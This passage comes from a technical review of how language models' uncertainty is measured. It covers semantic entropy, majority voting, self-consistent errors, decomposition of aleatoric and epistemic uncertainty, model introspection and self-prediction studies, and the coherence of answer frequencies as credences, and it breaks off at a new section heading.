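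*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how this can happen. It proves that answer entropy can fall during a chain of reasoning without the right answer becoming more probable. Suppose a model starts Henry's problem with probabilities of 0.4 for the right answer, 25, and 0.3 each for 40 and 35. If it then writes a step that overlooks the last 15 miles, the probability of 40 might rise to 0.9. Entropy would fall sharply, and so would the probability of 25. In tests on 16 models, falls in entropy were not reliably linked to the right answer in base models. The link was generally stronger after fine-tuning and training for reasoning, though it could weaken when the problems were too hard for the model.

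On MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote among eight removed about a quarter of the errors, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems where voting is at risk of failing, which roughly offsets this. With reasoning on, the Qwen models got fewer than half their samples right on 14% of the problems, compared with 37% with reasoning off. Voting rarely fails on the other problems, because the right answer already has most of the votes.

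Giving more weight to confident answers did not fix the majority vote where it failed. The study tested seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five sets of problems. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

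One of the candidate weights was the probability of the answer's own tokens. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability predicted right answers with reasoning off but wrong answers with reasoning on. The chain of thought largely determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the chain settled on that answer.

Agreement still predicted correctness well. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with reasoning on. On the other four sets, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81.

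Samples may also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of an answer. The same study cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that position had influenced some of the votes. Ding did not record the exact model versions, so the figures are rough. But if a model chooses option B partly because it comes second, 90% agreement on B is poor evidence of 90% confidence in the content of B.

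### Confident error or hidden doubt

A unanimous wrong answer has two possible explanations. The model may be confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in which case the low spread correctly reflects its credence, even though the belief is false. Or the model may hold information against Sydney that never shows up in the samples.

Critics of sampling often confuse measuring a model's credence with measuring whether it is correct. *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the field commits a category error because its scores measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. This is a serious objection to using the scores as a safeguard, but not to using them as a measure of credence. People can be completely certain of something false, and a good measure of their credence in it should then be close to 1.

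Researchers need evidence from outside the samples to tell the two explanations apart. Tan and colleagues provide some with classifiers trained on hidden states. The classifiers' AUROC on self-consistent errors was well above chance, so the hidden states differed between repeated errors and right answers. But the classifiers may have learned only that models tend to get questions on obscure subjects wrong, which would not show that a model doubted Sydney in particular.

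*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. The researchers asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A classifier then used the model's hidden states to score every answer. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand. On 9% of all the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

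The obscurity of a question cannot explain that result, because all the candidates answer the same question. But the classifier had about 2,000 training questions of the same four kinds, so it may combine information from the model in ways the model does not. The experiment also did not require the samples to agree with one another. It is therefore better evidence that models have knowledge they do not express than that they doubt the answers they repeat.

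Intervening on the hidden states is a stronger test because it shows whether the information in them can affect the answer. *HACK* first sorted questions by whether a model answered them correctly in all six attempts or in none. It then changed the prompt slightly and looked for errors on the questions the model had answered correctly every time. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Such errors occurred on 3% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly.

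The researchers then shifted the model's hidden states along a vector pointing from typical wrong answers towards typical right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had previously got right, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong. This suggests that the model could sometimes have produced the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on previously known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Semantic entropy was one of the three measures. The polar bear example suggests that the model's certainty may have depended on the wording of the prompt, rather than that it secretly doubted these answers. A model could name the polar bear every time under one prompt and the Arctic fox nearly every time under another, and so look certain under both.

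A direct test of hidden doubt would start with unanimous wrong answers, then check whether the model's hidden states favour a rival answer to the same question and whether strengthening that signal makes the sampled answers disagree. None of these experiments did all of this. Self-consistent errors are harder for classifiers on hidden states to detect than inconsistent ones, as one would expect if the model is simply wrong, with no hidden doubt, in many of these cases. The classifiers still do better than chance, so in other cases the model probably represents something that the samples leave out.

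### Several right answers

Disagreement can be equally misleading when a question has more than one right answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an early version of the entropy method with 200 samples per question. On HumanEval, the set of programming problems, the AUROC fell as models became larger. Larger models solved harder problems, but they also wrote many different correct programs. The paper concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows the answer. The variety of correct programs may also explain why semantic entropy did no better than guessing on HumanEval in the later comparison by Ou and colleagues.

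Factual questions can have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) contrast two medical questions. The first is which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only correct answer is insulin, so different answers suggest that the model is unsure. The second is which medication treats type 2 diabetes. Several do, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so a well-informed model might name any of them.

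Ambiguous questions differ from questions with several right answers, because each reading may have only one. "When did the series *The Office* end?" could refer to the American or the British version. *MAQA* (2024) found that the AUROC of uncertainty scores dropped much more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions seem to ask for a single answer.

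Requests for a random choice are an extreme case. A model that picks a whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probabilities would have an entropy of 4.6 nats, close to the highest possible, without being unsure of anything. But experiments by Jang and colleagues showed that instruction-tuned models often settle on one number. Their low entropy does not show confidence either, because the request has no right answer.

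### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. A model's uncertainty about who directed a film is epistemic because more data could resolve it.

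Tomov and colleagues express the distinction as a formula. Let p\* be the true distribution of right answers and p the model's answer distribution. Then

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution and measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

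KL(p\* ‖ p) = p₁\* log(p₁\* / p₁) + p₂\* log(p₂\* / p₂) + …

If a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is −log p(right answer). Tomov and colleagues use this to explain why entropy detects errors on ordinary trivia. When the entropy is high, no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. When the entropy is low, the leading answer may be right or may be a self-consistent error, but a model with a low average loss cannot make such errors often. For example, if the average loss is 0.3 nats, the right answer can have a probability of 0.02 or less on at most 8% of questions. Later training may raise the average loss, which would weaken this limit.

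The argument fails when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.67 and another 0.33, for an entropy of 0.63 nats. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is the same, but 1.11 nats if only the less likely answer is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish such cases. Semantic entropy, self-consistency and cluster counts are all such scores when they use only the clusters' probabilities.

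Combining several models in an ensemble does not solve the problem. If one model always names metformin as a treatment for type 2 diabetes and another always names sulfonylureas, both are right, but researchers would usually take their complete disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for two existing question sets by counting how often facts occur together in text. For the princesses in *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or shares of 0.67 and 0.33. On these sets, existing uncertainty scores did little better than guessing.

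Whether this standard measures ignorance is debatable, though. If a model names Elsa in 99% of its replies and Anna in 1%, its epistemic uncertainty by this formula is 0.89 nats, although every reply is correct. A model that gives the right answer to a single-answer question in only 67% of its replies scores 0.40 nats, so the model that is often wrong is rated as better informed. The formula makes sense if the goal is for a model to match how often each answer occurs in text, but the ratio of Elsas to Annas is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the model can name a princess.

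### Clarifying the question first

Since the answer distribution alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, researchers need to add something. One method, from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), first generates several clarified versions of the question and then samples answers to each. It divides the entropy of all the answers taken together, H(answer), into two parts:

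H(answer) = average entropy within each clarification + disagreement between clarifications

Suppose a model answers the question about *The Office* with 2013 half the time and 2003 half the time, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. These replies alone don't show whether the spread comes from the ambiguity of the question. If the model always says 2013 when the question specifies the American series and 2003 when it specifies the British one, the entropy within each clarification is zero, and all 0.69 nats come from the ambiguity. If the model still splits evenly after each clarification, both clarifications produce the same distribution of answers, and the ambiguity explains none of the spread.

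Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the method can still confuse ambiguity with ignorance. A model that knows only the American series might answer 2013 to both versions of the question, hiding a real ambiguity. Or it might give different years for two wordings of the same clarification, making a clear question look ambiguous.

Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. A model writes possible clarifications of a question, a program groups those with the same meaning, and the score is the entropy of the groups. The model can also estimate how plausible each interpretation is. For example, a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill more likely concerns the American note than the Canadian one. Over three sets of questions, about text, images and databases, neither this method nor the one that used answers detected ambiguity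 well, with average AUROCs of 0.633 and 0.609 respectively. The method without answers used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* raises a different objection, which is that the uncertainty left after a clarification need not be ignorance. If someone asks for the result of a coin toss and specifies exactly which toss they mean, the outcome is still random. The paper therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

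- Specification uncertainty is the amount that learning what the user meant would remove.
- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains once the question is clear.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the amount that a better model would remove, which the paper estimates from disagreement between models or versions of a model.

It tested how well each part identifies unclear questions. One test used 1,000 questions in both complete and damaged versions, from a set called CoQAR-U, and the other used 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. These are the AUROCs for two small Gemma models:

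| Score | Gemma E2B, damaged | Gemma E2B, ambiguous | Gemma E4B, damaged | Gemma E4B, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.771 | 0.668 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.537 | 0.510 | 0.576 | 0.507 |
| Epistemic | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.530 | 0.546 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.734 | 0.502 | 0.761 | 0.487 |

The total without clarifications is the closest to ordinary semantic entropy. It detected damaged questions fairly well but detected ambiguous ones no better than chance. In this test, ambiguous questions did not produce more varied answers than clear ones, perhaps because the models often picked one reading and answered that. This fits the explanation in *MAQA*. Low entropy on an ambiguous question may therefore not show that the model has understood what the user wanted.

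Of the three parts, the one labelled residual aleatoric best predicted wrong answers to questions like those in training. This is unexpected if that part measures randomness in the world, because a factual question with one answer has none once its meaning is clear. For such questions, any spread that predicts errors must largely reflect missing knowledge. The calculation counts a model's uncertainty about a fact as randomness in the world because it treats each model's own probabilities as a possible true distribution.

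Clarification also doesn't help with the question about *Frozen*, which is already clear but has two right answers. To find out what the model believes, a researcher could ask separately whether Elsa is a princess in the film and whether Anna is. A model that knows the film should say yes to both every time, even if its answers to the original question are split between the two.

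## Whether a model can state its answer distribution without sampling

Researchers could learn a model's answer distribution without sampling if the model could report it in a single reply. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split when its prompt contained those figures, but the model that split its *Frozen* answers two to one between Elsa and Anna would have to supply the figures itself.

It is easy to confuse this ability with two others:

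- **Predicting whether it will be right.** In the *Frozen* case the model should be certain that it will, since both names are correct.
- **Predicting its next answer.** The best prediction is Elsa, which will fail a third of the time however well the model knows itself.
- **Predicting its whole answer distribution.** This means giving Elsa about 67% and Anna about 33%.

A model can predict its own answers without being able to predict whether they are correct. If it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it could predict its next answer perfectly and still wrongly expect to be right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) explains that correctness depends on the world, which the model cannot consult, whereas the model can compute its own answer. The paper also reviews earlier attempts to train models to predict their own correctness. Several studies found some evidence that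 the skill carries over to new questions.

### Information about the spread before the reply

To report its answer distribution without sampling, a model would need some information about that distribution before it replies. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked for such information in the hidden states of five open models. For each question, the model wrote one answer by greedy decoding, and the researchers saved its hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and again at the end of the answer. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy of those ten, and labelled it high or low. They trained a probe, which was a linear classifier, to predict the label from a single hidden state.

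Probes that read the end of the answer had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Those that read the end of the question did only slightly worse, so some information about the spread of answers exists before the model produces any tokens.

The highest figures are partly an artefact of the question set. They came from Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, the only one of the four sets with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions usually have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so a probe can score well just by recognising them.

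The probes also worked well when two 70-billion-parameter models answered in full sentences, where the first word often gives no clue to the answer. This suggests that the probes detect more than the model's uncertainty about its first token, which was a possible explanation for the results on short answers because those often begin with the key word.

A probe might also learn which topics tend to produce scattered answers. To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had been around 0.9 for most questions, also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages. The topics had not changed, so the probe was not relying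 on topic alone. The test did not include irrelevant passages, so the estimate may have fallen partly because a passage was present, whatever it contained.

The probes predict only whether entropy is high or low. A probe for the *Frozen* question could not recover the names Elsa and Anna or their shares. The theory of semantic calibration assumes more than the probes show, namely that a model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. A probe is also separate from the model, so its success does not show that the model can put the same information into words.

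### Predicting the next answer

A model can predict without any self-knowledge that it will name Paris as the capital of France, because most models would. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, a special relation that people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing whether you are hungry without having to observe your own behaviour. The usual test for a language model is whether it predicts its own answers better than another model can.

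Binder and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to predict a property of its answer, because a model asked to predict the answer itself could just answer the question as usual. For example, they might give a model a list of animals and ask for the second letter of the animal it would name next. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

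Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always guesses the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts, though the properties stayed the same. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that GPT-4o, for instance, learned to predict Llama. These are the results for that pair:

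| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own predictions correct | The other model's predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted its own answers much better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model and had been trained on thousands of Llama's answers. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. This is good evidence that Llama was not relying only on public facts about language models, which GPT-4o could also have used.

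Binder and colleagues then compared distributions. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model should predict "a" at that rate. They sampled each real and each hypothetical question 20 times at temperature 1. For Llama on animal lists, the average gap between the two sets of shares fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, while the cross-trained model had a gap of 21.3. Llama's gap fell even though the training examples contained only one answer per prompt, and so no information about how likely the alternatives were. Llama improved less on other properties.

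Llama gave a single letter as each prediction rather than stating a distribution, so the researchers had to sample 20 predictions to see that their spread matched the spread of its answers. A user who wanted Llama's answer distribution could just as easily sample the answers themselves.

Binder and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model simulates its own answer. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it would arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the predictions matched the spread of the answers but failed for longer replies. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story or the length of a reply, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. An answer that depends on a long chain of reasoning would presumably be just as hard to simulate.

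Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model might predict its own answers better than another model does simply because the two models differ. Llama's guesses will tend to fit Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o's will, because the guesses and the behaviour come from the same model. A fairer comparison would be with a near-copy of the model.

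Researchers tested 21 open models, including near-copies trained from different random seeds, on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. They measured how much more probable each model found one sentence than the other, and separately asked the model which sentence was better. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-copy. The researchers found no such advantage. The agreement between two models' results depended only on how similar the models were.

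These models had no training in predicting themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the findings of Binder and colleagues. Their design makes it unlikely that Llama's predictions relied on public facts, but the result shows that their comparison leaves open whether a near-copy of Llama could have predicted its answers equally well. This matters for the claim that Llama has information about itself that no other system could have, but not for someone who only wants to predict Llama's answers, since a simulated answer is still a good prediction.

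*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested models without fine-tuning them first. In one task, a model predicted a particular word near the start of the reply it would give to an open-ended request. In another, it read an ethical dilemma and predicted the probabilities it would assign to two actions after reasoning step by step. Across these and two other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

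This comparison is weaker than that of Binder and colleagues. The rival models had no examples of the target's behaviour, so they had little to base their predictions on except what they would have said themselves. Any model would then predict itself best, whether or not it had privileged access. The researchers probably increased this effect by keeping only the 196 of 750 dilemmas on which three models disagreed strongly. The design makes it hard to succeed using general facts about language models, but it doesn't rule out the advantage a model has when the answers it must predict are its own.

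The dilemmas also do not test whether a model can predict its answer distribution. The target was the average of the probabilities that the model stated after reasoning, over ten runs, and nobody counted how often it chose each action. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to this target than the probabilities it gave when asked for an immediate judgment, but the request to predict may simply have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that this request made Qwen3-32B spread its attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

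A further experiment more convincingly rules out public facts as the source of the model's predictions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words, which it could not have learned from public texts. Afterwards, the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that had not appeared in training. But its correct predictions might not be reports about itself, because it might have learned to produce a certain word whenever it saw a certain question, even when the prompt asked for something else.

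### Inferring the temperature

Temperature affects how much a model's answers vary, so a model that could detect its own temperature would have some information about their spread. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and reported a low temperature. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and reported a high one.

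Comșa and Shanahan count these replies as a minimal form of introspection. On their definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature influenced the sentence, and the sentence led to the report. They offer the examples to clarify the concept. They did not measure how often Gemini was right, but they acknowledge that its judgments were not always accurate.

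Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly report a fever, but he hasn't learned of it by introspection. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it come from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with as little computation.

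They repeated the elephant test on two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied the request. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said that their temperature was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a "factual" one. The researchers then asked all four models to judge whether sentences had been written at a low or high temperature. The models that had written the sentences did no better than the others, and none of the judgments beat chance on average.

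Public facts about how temperature affects style can explain the reports. Any other source of information is unlikely because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its logits, so nothing in the network reflects the setting before the first token is sampled. After that, the setting can affect the network only through the sampled text, which an outsider can also read. The model could still have an advantage over an outsider if it noticed that the text contained tokens it had given low probabilities, but there was no sign of this in the experiment.

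A model cannot predict how much its answers will vary at a temperature chosen by the user unless the prompt states that temperature. Otherwise, it could at most predict the answer distribution at a fixed setting, such as temperature 1.

### Describing the whole distribution

In *SelfReflect*, unlike in the other experiments, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question and how likely each one is. A good summary might be "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille".

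Scoring such a summary is difficult because it has to be compared with a distribution rather than with a correct answer. Kirchhof and colleagues start from the idea that an ideal summary helps a reader predict the model's next answer exactly as well as a large set of samples would. If A is the set of samples, S the summary and B a further answer from the same model, then

p(B | A) = p(B | S)

They prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a fill-in-the-blank test that a program can run:

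1. The model answers the question 50 times at temperature 1. It then gives 50 more answers to serve as test material.
2. The program removes one word from a test answer, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901".
3. A second model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the first 50 answers.
4. The program measures how far apart the two predictions are, using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other.

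In the researchers' example, the judge assigns "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 when given the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 when given the samples. If all words count as equally far apart, about a tenth of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions match. The program repeats the test for every significant word in the 50 test answers and for 1,000 questions from each question set. The SelfReflect score is the average distance, and lower is better.

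Kirchhof and colleagues checked the metric on summaries of known quality. It scored a good summary higher than one with altered facts in 99% of cases, and higher than an accurate but incomplete one in 93%. When a language model rated the summaries directly, it scored the complete one higher than the incomplete one only 47% of the time. The metric also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

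The metric is less precise about exact percentages. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could compare stated and sampled percentages directly, its rankings of summaries for a single question had a correlation of 0.65 with the correct ranking. When they averaged over the whole question set, its ranking matched the correct one perfectly, so the metric is better suited to comparing models than to judging a single summary.

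The main experiment used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The baseline was the model's plain greedy answer, with no mention of alternatives. This is harder to beat than it sounds, because when all the samples agree, the plain answer is the best possible summary. These are the scores for six of the 16 instruction-tuned models, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Questions where all samples agree | Plain answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
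|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

When the models had to write a summary in one pass, most did no better than the plain answer, and many did worse. Three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer gained about two points by reasoning first. Kirchhof and colleagues write that no one-pass method beats the plain answer. Their claim overlooks these small gains but is generally right.

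The models did much better when they first saw 10 or 20 of their own sampled answers. With 20 samples, 15 of the 16 models beat the plain answer. So most of the models could write a good summary once they had the information, but they struggled to get it without sampling.

A model that sees the samples first only has to read and summarise them, though. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same data, so inside knowledge gave it little or no advantage. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could sample several answers out of the user's sight, compare them and report its uncertainty. This would count as introspection on their definition but not on the stricter one, because an outsider could follow the same procedure. The model would also still be sampling, even if the user saw only one reply.

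### What the summaries get wrong

Kirchhof and colleagues looked for errors in the one-pass summaries that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after chain-of-thought reasoning. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each summary and each set of samples contained one answer or several. On 36% of the questions, the summary listed several options although the samples contained essentially one. On another 7%, it gave one answer although the samples disagreed.

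For example, all ten printed samples give 1988 as the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition. The summary gives 1988 as the most likely year but includes 1986 as a possibility. For the question of which A-road passes through Preston and Harrogate, seven of the ten printed samples give the A65 and three give the A59. The summary's answer is that no single A-road passes through both, which appears in none of those samples.

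The 36% figure may be somewhat too high. Gemini's instructions allowed a set of samples to count as agreeing despite one or two stray answers, but a summary that mentioned even one unlikely alternative counted as listing several answers. A summary could therefore count as a mismatch for correctly mentioning a rare answer.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries expressed uncertainty almost independently of whether the samples disagreed. Their figures for each question set allow a closer look. These are the shares of summaries that listed several options:

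| Questions | When the samples agreed | When the samples disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% |
| All three | 67% | 85% |

The summaries reflected the spread to some extent on TriviaQA, but hardly at all on SimpleQA, the hardest set. Part of the overall difference arose because the model hedged more on harder sets, where its samples also disagreed more often. Its hedging seems to have depended somewhat on how difficult a set of questions was, but much less on whether its answers to a particular question would vary.

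The longer lists in the chain-of-thought summaries still contained the true answer more often than the plain answers did (74% versus 71%), as judged by a language model that compared both with the reference answers. The reasoning sometimes brought up a correct answer that greedy decoding had missed. A user looking for possible answers might want such a list even if it does not accurately describe what the model would say.

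The wording of the prompts may explain some of the mismatch. A model prompted for the possible answers to a question could reasonably list those that a well-informed person would consider, which need not match the answers in its own samples.

Models trained to reason at length did no better. QwQ 32B's score worsened from 96 for a plain answer to 105 for a summary after reasoning, and that of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 worsened from 96 to 108. Both scores improved to about 90 when the models summarised 20 samples. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B also did slightly worse with reasoning than with a plain answer.

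Reasoning can nevertheless make a model's stated confidence in a single answer more reliable. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered before stating its confidence, while semantic entropy remained reliable. Forcing the model to write a long chain of thought before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that the chain lets the model explore its own distribution, much as repeated sampling does.

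This is compatible with the failure of the summaries. A model can give a useful confidence score just by detecting that it keeps producing different answers, but to describe its answer distribution it has to produce the right alternatives in the right proportions. The alternatives in a single chain are also a poor substitute for independent samples, because each one depends on what the model has already written.

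### Training a model to describe its spread

If models fail because they misunderstand the request or have never practised the task, training might help. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) covers the simpler case in which a model learns to state its confidence in one answer. In one experiment, a small model, T5-base, answered questions about passages from SQuAD. Its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the 0.771 of a baseline that used the wording of the answers. The training and test questions both came from SQuAD, so the result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

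Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B to summarise its whole distribution. They had summaries written from sampled answers to 10,000 questions and fine-tuned the model to produce these summaries from the question alone. They then tested it on the training questions, on new questions from the same set and on questions from another set. These are the SelfReflect scores, where the score before training is for the plain answer:

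| Training questions | Passes through the data | Training questions | New questions, same set | New questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | None | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 92 | 98 | 94 |

Scores on the training questions kept improving, but the gains did not consistently carry over to new questions. After 20 passes through the TriviaQA data, the model scored six points higher on the training questions and three points lower on new TriviaQA questions. Kirchhof and colleagues infer that it memorised individual summaries instead of learning a general way to describe its own distribution. They also tried DPO, with the sampled summaries as preferred replies and plain answers as rejected ones, but this did not consistently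 help either.

In Binder and colleagues' experiments, training a model to predict a single property of its answer did carry over to new kinds of prompts. They used three times as many examples and mostly much larger models, so scale may account for some of the difference. Their task was also easier, since the model only had to simulate one short answer and report one fact about it. To describe a distribution, a model would have to turn several internal probabilities into words and percentages in one reply. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model could learn to turn an internal probability of 80% into the statement "I'm 80% confident". After training on 10,000 examples, Qwen3 8B had not learned to do this for several answers at once.

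## Whether answer frequencies behave like degrees of belief

Models rarely describe their own answer distributions well, so researchers still have to sample. Treating each answer's share of the samples as a credence assumes that the probability that a model gives an answer equals its credence that the answer is correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call this assumption sampling faithfulness in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, and say that work on self-consistency and semantic entropy usually relies on it without stating it. The assumption can be tested, because credences should obey the laws of probability, stay stable when the question is reworded and respond to evidence.

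### A claim and its negation

The answer shares in one set of samples always sum to one, so incoherence can appear only between questions. Suppose a model is asked three questions 100 times each. It names David Fincher 70 times in reply to "Who directed Fight Club?", says yes 90 times to "Did David Fincher direct Fight Club?" and says yes 25 times to "Is it true that David Fincher did not direct Fight Club?". Read as credences, these results give 0.70, 0.90 and 0.75 for the proposition that Fincher directed the film. The two yes rates sum to 1.15, so anyone who used them as betting prices would be open to a Dutch book.

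The mismatch between 70 and 90 is incoherent only because the film had one director. The question about princesses in *Frozen* has two right answers, so a similar mismatch there need not be incoherent.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such a test on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026. They used 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, for example, a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. They asked the model whether each label applies, whether it does not apply, and which of the three applies. They read the probabilities of the first token instead of sampling. The answers were single words given without reasoning, so these probabilities should be close to the answer frequencies that unlimited sampling at temperature 1 would produce.

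The probabilities of "yes" to a claim and to its negation had a sum that differed from one by 0.293 on average. For entailment, the model gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", a total of 0.53. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" was the more likely answer to both questions, so a majority vote would have rejected both the claim and its negation.

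When Qwen gave its probabilities as numbers, the average error fell to 0.122, and the sums tended to exceed one instead of falling below it. Li and colleagues infer that the incoherence comes partly from how the probabilities are measured. That seems right, since two methods that err in opposite directions cannot both be measuring the same credence accurately.

The direct questions also gave different probabilities from the multiple-choice question, which is the closest format in this experiment to an open question. A label's probability differed between the two formats by 0.131 on average, and the three separate "yes" probabilities summed to only 0.71. Rescaling them to sum to one still left an average difference of 0.085.

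This result comes from one model with its reasoning mode off, and others may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

### Questions with two steps

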